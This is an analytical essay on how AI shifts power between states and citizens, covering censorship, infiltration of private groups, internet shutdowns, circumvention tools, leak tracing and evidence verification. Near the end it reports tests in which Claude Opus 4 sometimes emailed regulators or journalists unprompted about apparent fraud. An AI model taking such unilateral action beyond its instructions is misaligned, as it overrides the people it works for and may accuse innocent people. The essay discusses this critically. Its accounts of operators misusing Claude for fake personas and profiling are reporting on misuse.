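The best-known evidence on what censors look for comes from China. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) draws on about 3.7 million posts collected from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011. The study's software downloaded posts before the censors reached them, then checked later which had disappeared. Overall, censors deleted about 13 percent.

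The researchers then looked at 87 bursts of discussion and compared the deletion rate during each burst with the usual rate for the same subject. When the burst was about a protest or something else that might bring people together, the rate rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point for bursts about government policies and by 4 points for those about other news. During the protest-related bursts, censors deleted posts that supported the state as well as those that attacked it. They also suppressed a false rumor that iodized salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province after Japan's Fukushima nuclear accident.

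King and colleagues conclude that the censors were trying to stop people from acting together, not from complaining. That goal makes sense under the threshold model, in which people join a protest after seeing others join. But the study could not measure arrests, or posts that people were afraid to write. In 2019, Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argued that censors had tolerated some of the criticism only because the government had asked for public comments on its policies. The posts King and colleagues studied also date from before Xi Jinping took power, and censorship has tightened since.

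In 2011 censors did most of this work by reading posts themselves. Users could easily fool keyword filters, for example by writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like "harmony", a government slogan. Filters also caught harmless posts. A search for Zengcheng, where migrant workers had rioted, would also find posts about the town's lychee harvest. Individual websites employed up to 1,000 censors to tell the difference, and these censors usually deleted a post within a day.

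A language model can tell posts about riots from harmless ones, recognize many puns, and check a post before anyone else sees it. The speed may matter more than the savings on censors' wages, because a post calling people to a square at seven in the evening has to be deleted before then to keep them from gathering.

Some evidence suggests this change has begun. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to flag sensitive material. The priority topics included pollution scandals, financial fraud and labor disputes, all of which have led to protests in China. The leak shows that someone was building an AI censor, but not who used it or how well it worked. Nobody has yet measured what AI censors delete, as King and colleagues did for human censors.

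### Fake members and fake friends

A private chat group keeps censors out only if none of its members is working for them. Infiltrating one used to take a lot of skilled labor, because an agent had to know the language and slang, keep a false life story consistent, and answer messages for weeks. AI can do much of this. Anthropic describes three operations that prepared or used false identities, some of which got much further than others.

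The surveillance vendor S2T had profiling software and more than 255 synthetic social media accounts. Claude wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas on both sides of Iranian politics. Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used the accounts in an operation. S2T's leaked brochure described a further stage, in which fake accounts would join private WhatsApp and Telegram groups, copy the member lists and try to hack the members' devices. Anthropic could not confirm that this happened.

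The China-based operator who was tracking Uyghurs in Syria went further and held real conversations, spending several days approaching people who might have access to Uyghur armed units and offering to pay them for information. Claude scored the candidates by how approachable they seemed and drafted messages in Syrian dialect. It also played an Arabic-speaking consultant, checking the deception for mistakes in dialect, military vocabulary and psychology. This let the operator, who knew no Arabic, keep up a believable exchange, but Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to become an informant. The operator also planned to attack Uyghur journalists abroad with bots and mass complaints, but there is no evidence that this went beyond planning.

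A state's opponents carried out the most fully developed case of infiltration. Anthropic linked a network of accounts to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and its political wing. The network told an AI agent to read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy the activist's style, and talk politics with the activist's contacts from a cloned account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize AI was involved. The network analyzed nearly 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran, and sent more than 30 contacts a fake news headline.

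The MEK network's methods endangered the people it hoped to win over. It had collected data from more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, job, politics and arrest history. If Iranian intelligence officers hacked one of the network's computers, they would get a ready-made list of dissidents.

These cases show that one person can run a convincing false identity in a language they don't speak, but not how often governments do this or how often it works. None of them involved an AI persona entering a protest group and helping police arrest its members.

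Once someone has infiltrated a group, AI can help analyze it. An Iranian user whom Anthropic banned built software to analyze a private Telegram group and map connections among its 244 members, using a copy of the group's data exported that day. Anthropic doesn't explain where the copy came from, but a single informer or unlocked phone could have supplied it.

Fake accounts can also mislead people about what the public thinks. A Turkish company used Claude to build a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts on X, aimed mainly at Malaysia, and someone asked it to give the sitting prime minister's account a million artificial views. A discontented person who sees such numbers could conclude that few others agree. But Anthropic found that most of the political content in its influence cases drew little or no response from real people, so these accounts may influence far fewer voters than their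 number suggests.

### Why large groups are hard to protect

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that any one member of a group is compromised, because the member is an informer or because someone has taken over the member's phone or account. One such member is enough to expose the whole group. If p is the risk for each member and n the number of members, the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

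For a group of 50, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. The table shows how the risk changes with the size of the group and what happens if AI doubles the risk for each member.

| Members | Exposed at 2% risk each | Exposed at 4% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 18% | 34% |
| 50 | 64% | 87% |
| 200 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

If the risk for each person is 2 percent, a group of about 34 members has an even chance of exposure. At 4 percent, a group of 17 does, so doubling each person's risk halves the size of group that is equally safe.

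The formula assumes that members' risks are independent. If all 50 had the same outdated model of phone, and a hacker could get into either all of the phones or none, the chance of exposure would be only 2 percent, but a successful hack would give the police every phone. The formula probably understates the risk for a group that already interests the police. An officer who fails to recruit or hack one member can try the next, so each member's risk depends on how badly the government wants to get in.

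Organizers can limit the damage by dividing 50 people into ten cells of five whose members don't know anyone in the other cells. The police still have a 64 percent chance of getting into at least one cell. But each cell has only about a 10 percent chance of exposure, so the average number of people exposed falls from about 32 to about five. Someone has to carry messages between the cells, though, and the police can learn much more from that person than from an ordinary member.

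Small cells can plan a protest well, but they are poor at drawing a large crowd, because thousands of people have to know about the protest and know that the others know too. A movement can plan in cells and then announce the protest openly, but it needs a working network to make the announcement.

### How often governments cut the network

Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, count at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Their count, for the digital rights group Access Now and its partners, includes blocks on single platforms such as WhatsApp. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns. Another 64, in 19 countries, came during protests or political instability, and officials publicly acknowledged only a third of those.

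The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* counts 916 shutdowns in 61 countries over seven years. Access Now counted 906 from 2023 to 2025 alone, so the Internet Society evidently uses a narrower definition. Of the Internet Society's 916 shutdowns, 70.8 percent lasted a day or less, which can be long enough to disrupt a march or hide the first night of a crackdown.

Iran has gone much further, cutting off its whole population from the internet for several weeks during the mass protests of January 2026, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). After the United States and Israel attacked in February, it imposed a second shutdown that lasted 88 days. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that this was the longest nationwide shutdown recorded by Freedom House, which monitors civil liberties.

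A government needs control of the network to cut it, but it doesn't need AI. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) explains that Iran's international traffic passes through state-controlled gateways and operators, so officials only have to give orders to a few companies. A shutdown also deprives the government of posts and messages that its AI could have analyzed. The government keeps its cameras and phone records, but it can no longer see online where a crowd plans to go next.

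Shutdowns hurt the economy and annoy people who had no plans to protest. Governments can reduce these effects by leaving some people connected. Iranians complain about "white SIM cards", which are exempt from filtering, and say that institutions close to the Revolutionary Guards stayed online while families and businesses were cut off. A government that keeps its own staff and supporters connected can probably keep a shutdown going for longer.

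In Nepal, a social media ban helped start an uprising. On September 4, 2025, the government blocked 26 platforms that had not met new registration rules. Mass protests followed and soon targeted corruption as well. Security forces reportedly killed more than 75 people. The government lifted the ban on September 8, and the prime minister resigned soon afterward. Censors can hide a single appeal from most people by deleting it, but blocking every popular platform gives everyone the same grievance at once, and everyone knows that others share it.

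During protests in 2025, Togo's government blocked Signal, Telegram, Facebook and other services. From July 1 to September 5, it also slowed the internet between nine in the morning and midnight, making it almost useless while people were awake.

### Ways around a shutdown

People who lose the network can pass messages directly between phones, connect through a satellite, or use a tool to get around blocking, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which hides which sites they visit. These methods differ in what they can carry and what they reveal.

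| Tool | Range | Capacity | What can give the user away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesh app | Roughly 10 to 100 meters per hop | Mostly text, shared among all nearby users | Radio signals that any phone nearby can receive |
| Satellite terminal | Anywhere with a clear view of the sky | Video, for a household or a café | The dish, its signals, or a neighbor |
| VPN | Anywhere with a connection to the outside world | Nearly that of the connection itself | Recognizable traffic, or a record of payment |

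### Mesh apps

A mesh app uses Bluetooth to send a message to nearby phones, which pass it on to phones near them. Bitchat, which the Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey released in 2025, lets a message make up to seven hops from phone to phone. Its developers reported nearly 50,000 downloads in Nepal on September 8, 2025, at the height of the protests. In January 2026 the Ugandan opposition leader Bobi Wine urged supporters to install it before an election, and the government cut the internet during the election. Downloads show demand, but there are no good figures for how many messages the app delivered.

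Whether a mesh works depends on how close together its users are. If d is the number of people per square meter, s the share of them running the app, and r the range of a phone in meters, the average user has

s × d × π × r²

other users within reach. For messages to spread across a large area, this number has to be about 4.5, according to mathematical models of randomly scattered points. Take a range of 30 meters. In a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometer, about 16 percent of them would have to be running the app. In a square with one person per square meter, one in 600 would be enough. Bodies block some of the signal, so the true share in a crowd would be higher, and people who carry messages across town in their pockets would help in the city. The difference is still enormous. A mesh can tell a crowd which street the police have closed, but it is much less useful for bringing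 the crowd together.

Mesh networks also have limited capacity. In a simple mesh, every phone repeats every message, so if 1,000 people each send one message a minute, each phone has to handle about 17 a second. Photos and videos would overwhelm the phones.

A mesh network leaves no record with a phone company, but an officer in the crowd can install the same app, read its public messages and add false ones. The software may also have flaws. Hong Kong protesters used a mesh app called Bridgefy in 2019, and in 2020 researchers showed that an attacker could identify its users and read their messages. Soon after Bitchat's release, a researcher found a way to impersonate a user's trusted contact.

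### Satellite links

A terminal for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, bypasses a country's gateways. It was almost the only way Iranians could reach the outside world in January 2026, although experts said Iran was jamming it. Iranian officials have since given conflicting accounts. On September 30 a deputy communications minister, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, said that if Starlink became widespread, the government would have to cut off the country's electricity in the next crisis. Days later the head of the national cyberspace center, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, said Iran had disabled terminals in January but did not explain how.

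Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Digital Impact Lab thinks Hakami's warning was meant to discourage people from buying terminals, because a power cut would also stop banks, hospitals and water pumps, and a terminal can run on a battery. Aghamiri's claim would discourage buyers too. But if jamming had solved the problem, the ministry would have had little reason to talk about electricity.

Governments have mostly gone after satellite terminals and their owners instead of the signal. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 satellite shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, compared with four in 2024. Eight were in Myanmar, where the military and several other armed groups closed Starlink cafés, arrested owners and confiscated equipment. Syria's communications ministry seized devices that connected more than 5,000 people. In Chad, officials disconnected two refugee camps for three days by suddenly demanding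 permit fees. After its war with Israel in June 2025, Iran made unauthorized use a crime punishable by prison, and possibly by death if a court finds that the user meant to act against the regime.

Terminals are also scarce. Estimates in January 2026 put the number in Iran at around 50,000. If ten people shared each terminal, half a million people would be connected, or about 0.6 percent of the population. That is easily enough to get video of a massacre out of the country, but far too few to organize a national strike.

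A dissident who connects by satellite instead of through a national phone company depends on a foreign company that can also cut the connection. In October 2025, SpaceX disabled more than 2,000 terminals near suspected scam centers in Myanmar, showing that it can switch off service in a chosen place. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025) warns that as satellite internet spreads, its providers face more government pressure over surveillance and censorship.

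### VPNs and other circumvention tools

A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it through a server abroad, so the local censor sees a connection to the server but not to the blocked site. Iranian officials admit that the vast majority of the population uses VPNs to reach services such as YouTube and Telegram. VPNs work well against blocks on particular sites, but they can't restore a connection that the government has cut, or speed up one that it has slowed, as in Togo.

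VPNs also became less reliable in Iran after the long shutdown. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) reports that users still found Instagram and TikTok extremely hard to reach, even with various VPNs. Cost also kept some people offline. One user remembered turning on a VPN for a minute at a time to load a few posts, and sometimes going without internet for four or five days to afford more data.

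Censors can often recognize a VPN from its traffic. In 2023 Mingshi Wu and colleagues showed that China's filters were blocking some connections because their data looked too random, which is typical of traffic encrypted from the first byte. They estimated that the rule would also block about 0.6 percent of ordinary connections if China applied it everywhere, and found that the censors used it only on selected networks abroad. Developers responded by making their traffic look more ordinary. AI could help censors find subtler patterns or help developers produce better disguises, but there is little public evidence of its effect.

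The state can also exploit the demand for these tools. Anthropic found that the Iranian malware developer described earlier was building web pages that were disguised as circumvention tools and attacked only visitors from inside Iran. The developer used Claude to write and test the software, not to run live attacks. Paying for a VPN with a bank card also leaves a record, so someone hurrying to get around a block can reveal their identity to the state that imposed it.

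### App stores

Most people get mesh apps and VPNs from Apple's or Google's app store, and a government can ask either company to remove them. In April 2025 the American developer Joshua Aaron released ICEBlock, an iPhone app that let people anonymously report sightings of US immigration agents and alerted other users within five miles. It gained more than a million users. Apple removed it on October 2, 2025, after Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded that the company do so.

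Apple said that law enforcement had given it information about safety risks. Officials had linked apps of this kind to a gunman who attacked an immigration office in Dallas that September. Aaron denied that ICEBlock endangered agents and compared it to map apps that warn drivers about speed traps. He later sued, arguing that officials had violated the right to free speech by pressuring Apple. Existing users could keep the app, but new users could not get it. Google also removed similar apps.

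The government only had to ask Apple to remove ICEBlock from its App Store. It didn't need to identify the app's users, break its security or win a court case. iPhone owners in the United States have no easy way to install apps from outside that store. China and Russia have used the same weakness. Apple removed an app that mapped police movements in Hong Kong in 2019, and it removed about 25 VPN apps from its Russian store in July 2024 at the request of the country's internet regulator.

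A website is harder to remove than an app. The Hong Kong map stayed online after its app disappeared, although websites are less convenient and governments can block them. Android phones have long allowed people to install apps from outside the official store, but in August 2025 Google announced that it would require developers of such apps to verify their identities, beginning in four countries in September 2026. It later promised that experienced users could still install apps from unverified developers through a more cumbersome process. A developer who writes a protest app under a false name may therefore have to either reveal their real name or reach only those experienced users.

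### What AI adds for organizers

AI could help organizers translate, plan, check new members and follow large discussions. There is much less evidence of this than of AI helping the state, partly because the evidence comes from AI companies that investigate misuse. Their reports will include a group that uses AI to impersonate an activist, but not one that uses a chatbot to translate leaflets.

AI is most likely to help organizers with translation. The same ability that let a Chinese-speaking operator write in Syrian dialect would let organizers from several language groups plan together, or let a movement explain itself to foreign journalists. Organizers can also use a model to draft a supply list, plan how to keep exits clear, or learn what the law requires of a march. No experiments have compared protests whose organizers used AI with protests whose organizers did not, so AI's effect on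 turnout or arrests is unknown.

Movements without leaders have difficulty managing large discussions. After Nepal's prime minister resigned, young protesters used a Discord chat server with more than 100,000 members to debate who should replace him. Several thousand members voted for Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister. Nobody could read everything the members wrote. An AI model could have summarized the discussion every hour and shown where people agreed.

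Some experimental support comes from Britain. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups discuss divisive political questions, and trained a model to write statements that each group could endorse. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But these participants had nothing to fear from one another. Anyone could join and vote in an open server like Nepal's, including foreigners and government agents, and a summary would have included whatever their fake accounts posted in bulk.

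AI is a weak tool for checking whether newcomers are genuine. An organizer could ask a model to look for contradictions in a newcomer's story, or use the profiling agents described earlier to search for the person's past. But a well-prepared AI persona would have few contradictions, and the police would want to find the organizer's files on recruits. A phone call is weaker evidence of identity than it used to be, because software can imitate a voice. The safest approach is still to meet newcomers in person and admit only people whom a trusted member has known for years. This keeps out AI personas, but human informers can still get in, and it limits how fast a group can grow.

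Organizers who expect a shutdown have one more reason to use open-weight models. They can't reach a chatbot on an American company's servers when the government cuts the network, but a model stored on a laptop can still translate and summarize. The laptop then holds the group's plans, so the organizers have to encrypt it and keep it away from the police.

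## Does AI help citizens expose abuse more than it helps the state find leakers?

Suppose a clerk in an interior ministry copies a file on prisoners who died in police custody and sends it to a reporter. The ministry will try to find out who copied the file, and the reporter will try to establish whether it is genuine and what it proves. AI helps both of them more than it helps the clerk, who takes the greatest risk.

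### Who opened the file

Finding a leaker is much easier than predicting who will protest. When a ministry's files appear in the press, it knows that someone leaked them, and its computers have usually recorded who opened or printed each one. Suppose the ministry has 10,000 employees and 2 percent of them open any given file. If a reporter publishes three files, and opening one makes an employee no more likely to open another, the expected number of innocent people who opened all three is 10,000 × 0.02³, or 0.08. In practice, colleagues share work and open the same files, so the ministry may have a dozen suspects instead of one, which is still few enough to question.

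Finding leakers doesn't require AI. Compliance Week's *How modern investigations actually solve data leaks* (2026) notes that many organizations assume they will never identify a source, although workplaces now record far more of what employees do. In January 2026, US prosecutors charged Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator with a top-secret clearance, and an FBI affidavit cited records of what he had searched for and printed. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026) describes the arrest of another contractor, Ian Brinksman, that October. Prosecutors allege that he shared information with a journalist and repeatedly opened intelligence reports unrelated to his job, which would be hard to allege without a record of what he opened.

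AI helps the state more before a leak than after one. A language model can compare what employees read with what their jobs require, and search their messages for signs of discontent. In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was using AI to look for hostility to Trump or Musk in staff communications. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with the team, but did not directly address the reported monitoring.

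As in any search for rare targets, most of the employees the software flags will be innocent, but the ministry can quietly stop them all from opening sensitive files without accusing anyone. This does the ministry little harm and may stop the leak.

Simple methods still get around some monitoring. Digimarc, which sells digital watermarks, points out that leak-prevention software can't detect someone photographing a screen. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the unit of the US Defense Intelligence Agency that watches for insider threats, copied classified information onto paper by hand. The FBI caught him after he offered the information to a foreign government. Belmore (2026), in *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*, reports that he faces up to life in prison. Laatsch was not a whistleblower, but his case suggests that contacting a recipient can be riskier than making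 the copy.

### Marked copies

The ministry can also give each employee a slightly different version of a document. Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once found a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had different patterns of single and double spaces between sentences. If a document has k places where the text can take either of two forms, the ministry can make

2^k

different copies. Ten places are enough for 1,024 people.

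Retyping the document removes double spaces, but it preserves word choices, such as "about" instead of "roughly". Writing hundreds of natural variations used to take too long for everyday documents, but a language model can do it automatically whenever someone opens a file.

The reporter can protect the clerk by publishing only part of the text. If there are 1,000 marked copies and the published excerpt contains four marks, about 62 people remain under suspicion. An AI paraphrase would remove most marks, but readers could no longer examine the original wording. The reporter also can't tell which words are marks without a second copy to compare, whereas the ministry has every version, an advantage that better AI won't remove.

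Files can identify people in other ways too. A photo may contain the place and time it was taken, and many color printers add tiny yellow dots that encode their serial number. The document that Reality Winner leaked from the NSA in 2017 had such dots, but investigators had an easier way to identify her because only six people had printed the report and she had emailed the news outlet from her work computer.

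AI can help the reporter look for hidden data and for facts that only a few employees could know. This is safest with an open-weight model on the reporter's own computer. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve even ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. If the clerk enclosed an anonymous letter, the ministry can also use AI to compare its style with the suspects' emails. AI is better at this than at finding an unknown author.

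If these methods fail, the government can go after the people and companies that handled the leak. In the Perez-Lugones case, the FBI searched the home of the Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took her devices. According to a court filing, agents couldn't get into her iPhone because it was in Apple's strictest security mode.

Prosecutors can also demand records from websites. *Feds trying to unmask ICE critics with grand jury* (Robinson, 2026) reports that they sent at least 35 grand jury subpoenas to platforms including Bluesky, X and Meta to identify pseudonymous critics of ICE. In November 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to stop them on behalf of four users. The government denies trying to suppress speech and says that ICE investigates credible threats. These users were critics rather than leakers, but a subpoena could also identify a leaker without any analysis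 of writing style.

### Reading a million pages

Suppose the clerk copied an archive of 1.5 million pages, with 300 words on each. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 30,000 hours, or about 15 working years. Processing the archive with a language model would take about 600 million tokens and cost between $60 and $6,000 at the prices assumed earlier. If the model flagged 2 percent of the pages as most likely to matter, and a reporter spent two minutes on each, checking them would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year.

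The Police Records Access Project, built by universities and news organizations, opened to the public in California in August 2025. It covers about 1.5 million pages from nearly 12,000 cases of police misconduct and use of force. Its developers used AI to help extract information and organize the files. A search by name can turn up an officer who was only a witness or whom investigators cleared, so users have to read the record before accusing anyone.

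ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, used AI to examine a smaller collection in early 2025. Senator Ted Cruz had published a list of more than 3,400 science grants that he said promoted "woke" ideas. ProPublica asked a language model why each grant might be on the list, and its journalists then confirmed every detail they published. One grant, for studying the evolution of mint plants, seems to have been listed partly because its description used the word "diversify".

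AI is much better at finding evidence of a crime in a leak than at showing that the leak contains none, because it is easier to check what a model finds than what it misses. If reporters read 300 random unflagged pages and found nothing important, up to 1 percent of the unflagged pages could still matter, at 95 percent confidence. In the clerk's archive, that would be as many as 14,700 pages.

### Checking that a leak is genuine

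Some leaked emails can be authenticated by their digital signatures. Many mail servers add a signature to each message, and it no longer matches if someone changes the text. In 2022, experts working for The Washington Post used these signatures to verify up to about 22,000 of the 129,000 emails on a copy of a drive from Hunter Biden's laptop. They couldn't verify the rest, which might still have been genuine.

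A spreadsheet usually has no such signature. On October 28, 2026, the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets published Icepick, an archive of records on more than 41,000 employees and contractors of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE. *Leak site publishes data on more than 41,000 DHS employees* (Starks, 2026) attributes the data to hackers calling themselves the Department of Peace. Reuters matched six people in the archive to outside records and phoned three others, according to *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* (Manríquez, 2026).

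Nine successful checks make it unlikely that someone invented most of the archive. If a quarter of the records were fake, nine chosen at random would all be genuine only about 7.5 percent of the time. But the checks would almost certainly miss a few dozen false names among 41,000 real ones. AI could search public records for everyone on the list, but a person would still have to resolve the doubtful cases.

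Investigators check video by matching buildings, signs and shadows to maps and satellite images, then lining up clips of the same event. AI can suggest where to look. In June 2025 Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, tested how well 20 AI models could locate 25 unpublished photos. Some of OpenAI's models did better than Google's image search, but models also gave confident wrong answers. A suggested street is still a useful lead because anyone can check it against the map.

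### Identifying masked officers

If the prisoners in the clerk's file died after a raid by masked police, the reporter may have video of the officers but no names. Activists in a similar position have used AI to identify US immigration agents. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist in the Netherlands, founded ICE List in June 2025 to name them. Ng explains in *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* that the project uses AI to generate an image of what an officer's whole face might look like when at least 35 percent of it is visible. Volunteers run that image through PimEyes, a face search engine, and check the social media profiles it finds.

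Skinner estimated that the project had named at least 20 masked officers this way, and that about 60 percent of the matches were wrong before volunteers checked them. At that rate, 20 correct matches would come with about 30 wrong ones. Skinner didn't say how many people were still wrongly named after the checks.

An insider gave ICE List far more names than AI did. *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that a DHS employee leaked details of roughly 4,500 immigration personnel in January 2026, after an ICE agent, Jonathan Ross, shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. ICE List also had more than 500 volunteers, and received guest lists from hotel staff and photographs of names on coffee cups. Soon after Skinner announced plans to publish the leaked names, junk traffic took the site offline for several days. Skinner thought such an attack would cost only a couple of thousand dollars.

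The Minneapolis shooting also shows what happens when people don't check carefully. Users of X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the agent in a video, and the face it produced spread with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that angry users went after at least two men named Steve Grove, a gun shop owner in Missouri and the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, neither of whom had any connection to the shooting. Hany Farid, a digital image expert, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to invent facial details, so a clear picture may look nothing like the person behind the mask. Journalists soon identified the agent as Ross, who was described in court documents about an earlier traffic stop.

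ICE says that naming agents endangers them and their families. Skinner publishes names without addresses, but concedes that a name is enough to find personal information. Ng notes that anyone can buy such information about most Americans. Icepick created a broader risk because it covered whole agencies rather than officers filmed making arrests. Only about a quarter of its records were for ICE, while more than 6,000 were for employees of the agency that handles immigration applications.

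Skinner's method was legal under US law in 2025. That June, Senator Marsha Blackburn introduced a bill that would set a prison term of up to five years for publishing a federal officer's name to obstruct an investigation or immigration operation. Other lawmakers wanted to make agents identify themselves, which would remove much of the reason to guess what their faces look like.

Private companies acted faster than Congress. Meta blocked links to ICE List in January 2026. After the Icepick leak, a DHS contractor asked for the data to be removed, saying it was stolen and gave real people's locations. *Leaked DHS employee archive, Icepick, faces challenges to stay online* (Starks, 2026) reports that the hosting company refused, arguing that the records described officials at work. The company that registered the web address suspended it, but the site soon returned at another address.

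The government has a much larger face search of its own. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that immigration agents have used the government's app on protesters as well as suspected immigrants. ICE has called the app's results "definitive", but 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a scan that returned two wrong names for one detained woman. Such an error can help put someone in detention, whereas an activist's false match can expose a stranger to threats.

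People who film federal agents may also end up in government files. *Advocates Sue Trump Administration Over Secret Dossiers on ICE Watchers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that DHS secretly collected personal data on people documenting its operations. In another suit, civil liberties groups are seeking records on retaliation against people who film agents (*ACLU Demands DHS Info On Filming Feds' Retaliation Policies*, Law360).

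### False evidence and false denials

Fabricated media makes abuse harder to expose in two ways. People believe things that never happened, as with Grok's picture of the agent, and officials can dismiss real recordings as fake. In September 2025, a video showed someone throwing a bag from a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, although his staff had already confirmed that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

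Governments can imitate whistleblowers too. Anthropic found an operation that used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. It linked the operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The speeches were meant to sound like those of independent witnesses and never mentioned the Emirates. The operation also published reports through a front group that had copied a real organization's identity. Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone delivered the testimony. If such cases become common, diplomats may trust genuine witnesses less.

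A simple calculation shows how cheap fakes weaken real evidence. Let the odds that a beating happened be the probability that it did divided by the probability that it did not. A video changes those odds by

new odds = old odds × P(video | beating) / P(video | no beating).

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the police beat a prisoner, then sees a video of the beating. When fakes are hard to make, such a video might be 1,000 times as likely to appear if the beating happened as if it didn't, and watching it raises the viewer's estimate to 99 percent. If easy fakery cuts that ratio to 10, the estimate rises only to 53 percent. A second, independent video with the same ratio would raise it to 92 percent.

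Footage from several witnesses is valuable because it is harder to fake than a single clip. Gizmodo notes that video investigations by Bellingcat and The New York Times contradicted the official account of the Minneapolis shooting. Someone faking that evidence would have had to make several clips consistent with one another and with the street where the shooting happened. AI will probably make this easier, though the difficulty still grows with each additional witness.

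Experiments have found that false denials sometimes work. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 American adults real political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The denial won back support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before people could generate convincing videos from a typed sentence, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

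Most people can't tell by looking whether a video is real. A 2024 review of 56 studies by Alexander Diel and colleagues found that people identified AI fakes correctly 55.5 percent of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. In 2025 Nuria Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detection software on fakes that had circulated online, and the detectors scored 45 to 50 percent lower than on older tests. A reporter who relied on one of these detectors could reject the clerk's real video or publish a fake.

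### Signed photographs

Provenance tools are meant to prove where a picture came from instead of looking for signs of fakery. Under the main standard, Content Credentials, a camera attaches a digital signature when it takes a photo, and editing software can add a signed record of changes. If someone alters the picture without recording the change, the signature no longer matches.

These tools are spreading but have serious gaps. Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs every photo from its camera app. That September, Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that the camera had not taken. In October, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real. A California law will require large platforms to show such information from 2027.

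A signature could also endanger the clerk if it identified the phone. Google tries to prevent this by using a different certificate for each photo, so that nobody can use them to link two pictures to one device. But a reporter who strips hidden data from a photo to protect its source usually strips the credentials too. Many genuine leaks will therefore have no proof of origin, so the public would be wrong to treat every unsigned picture as a fake.

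### When fewer people know

AI can also prevent leaks by reducing the number of people who know about the abuse. The formula for a protest group's risk of exposure applies here too, except that here a larger group raises the government's risk. If each employee has a 2 percent chance of reporting the abuse, a unit of 50 has a 64 percent chance of producing at least one whistleblower, compared with 2 percent for a single operator. A smaller staff also has fewer people who could refuse an order.

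The real drop could be larger, because a ministry that needs only five people can choose the five most loyal. In Mali, a consultant working with Claude could switch off the warrant check without having to explain it to a team of engineers. But someone who runs an entire system can reveal much more than a clerk who sees one file, so automation probably makes leaks rarer but larger.

AI doesn't remove every witness. Guards, drivers and doctors may still see what happens to a prisoner, even if no analyst reads the dossier that led to the arrest. The DHS employee who leaked 4,500 names was reacting to a shooting that people across the country had seen on video.

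Automated systems also leave logs. An official can tell a subordinate to ignore a warrant rule without writing anything down, but software needs a written instruction, and a copy of the code or the operator's prompts could show a court who gave that instruction. But the government usually controls these records and can delete them or use them to trace whoever copied them. They are most useful for exposing abuse when a judge, an independent inspector or a new government can obtain them.

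An AI model could in principle report abuse itself. In tests that Anthropic published in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when testers gave it access to email and told it to act boldly. But a model that sees only part of the evidence may accuse innocent people, and a ministry that runs its own model can block the model's access to email.

### Disclosure by AI companies

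A company that hosts an AI model can expose abuse without an insider having to take any risk. Anthropic did this when it published its findings on the surveillance operations described earlier, and its evidence supported what Forbidden Stories had learned from leaked files about one vendor. Companies can also alert one another. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

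*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on leading AI companies to do more to curb misuse by governments that pursue critics abroad. When companies publish the abuses they find, they give journalists and courts leads they would not otherwise have. However, each company chooses which cases to reveal, and outsiders can rarely inspect the conversations behind its conclusions.

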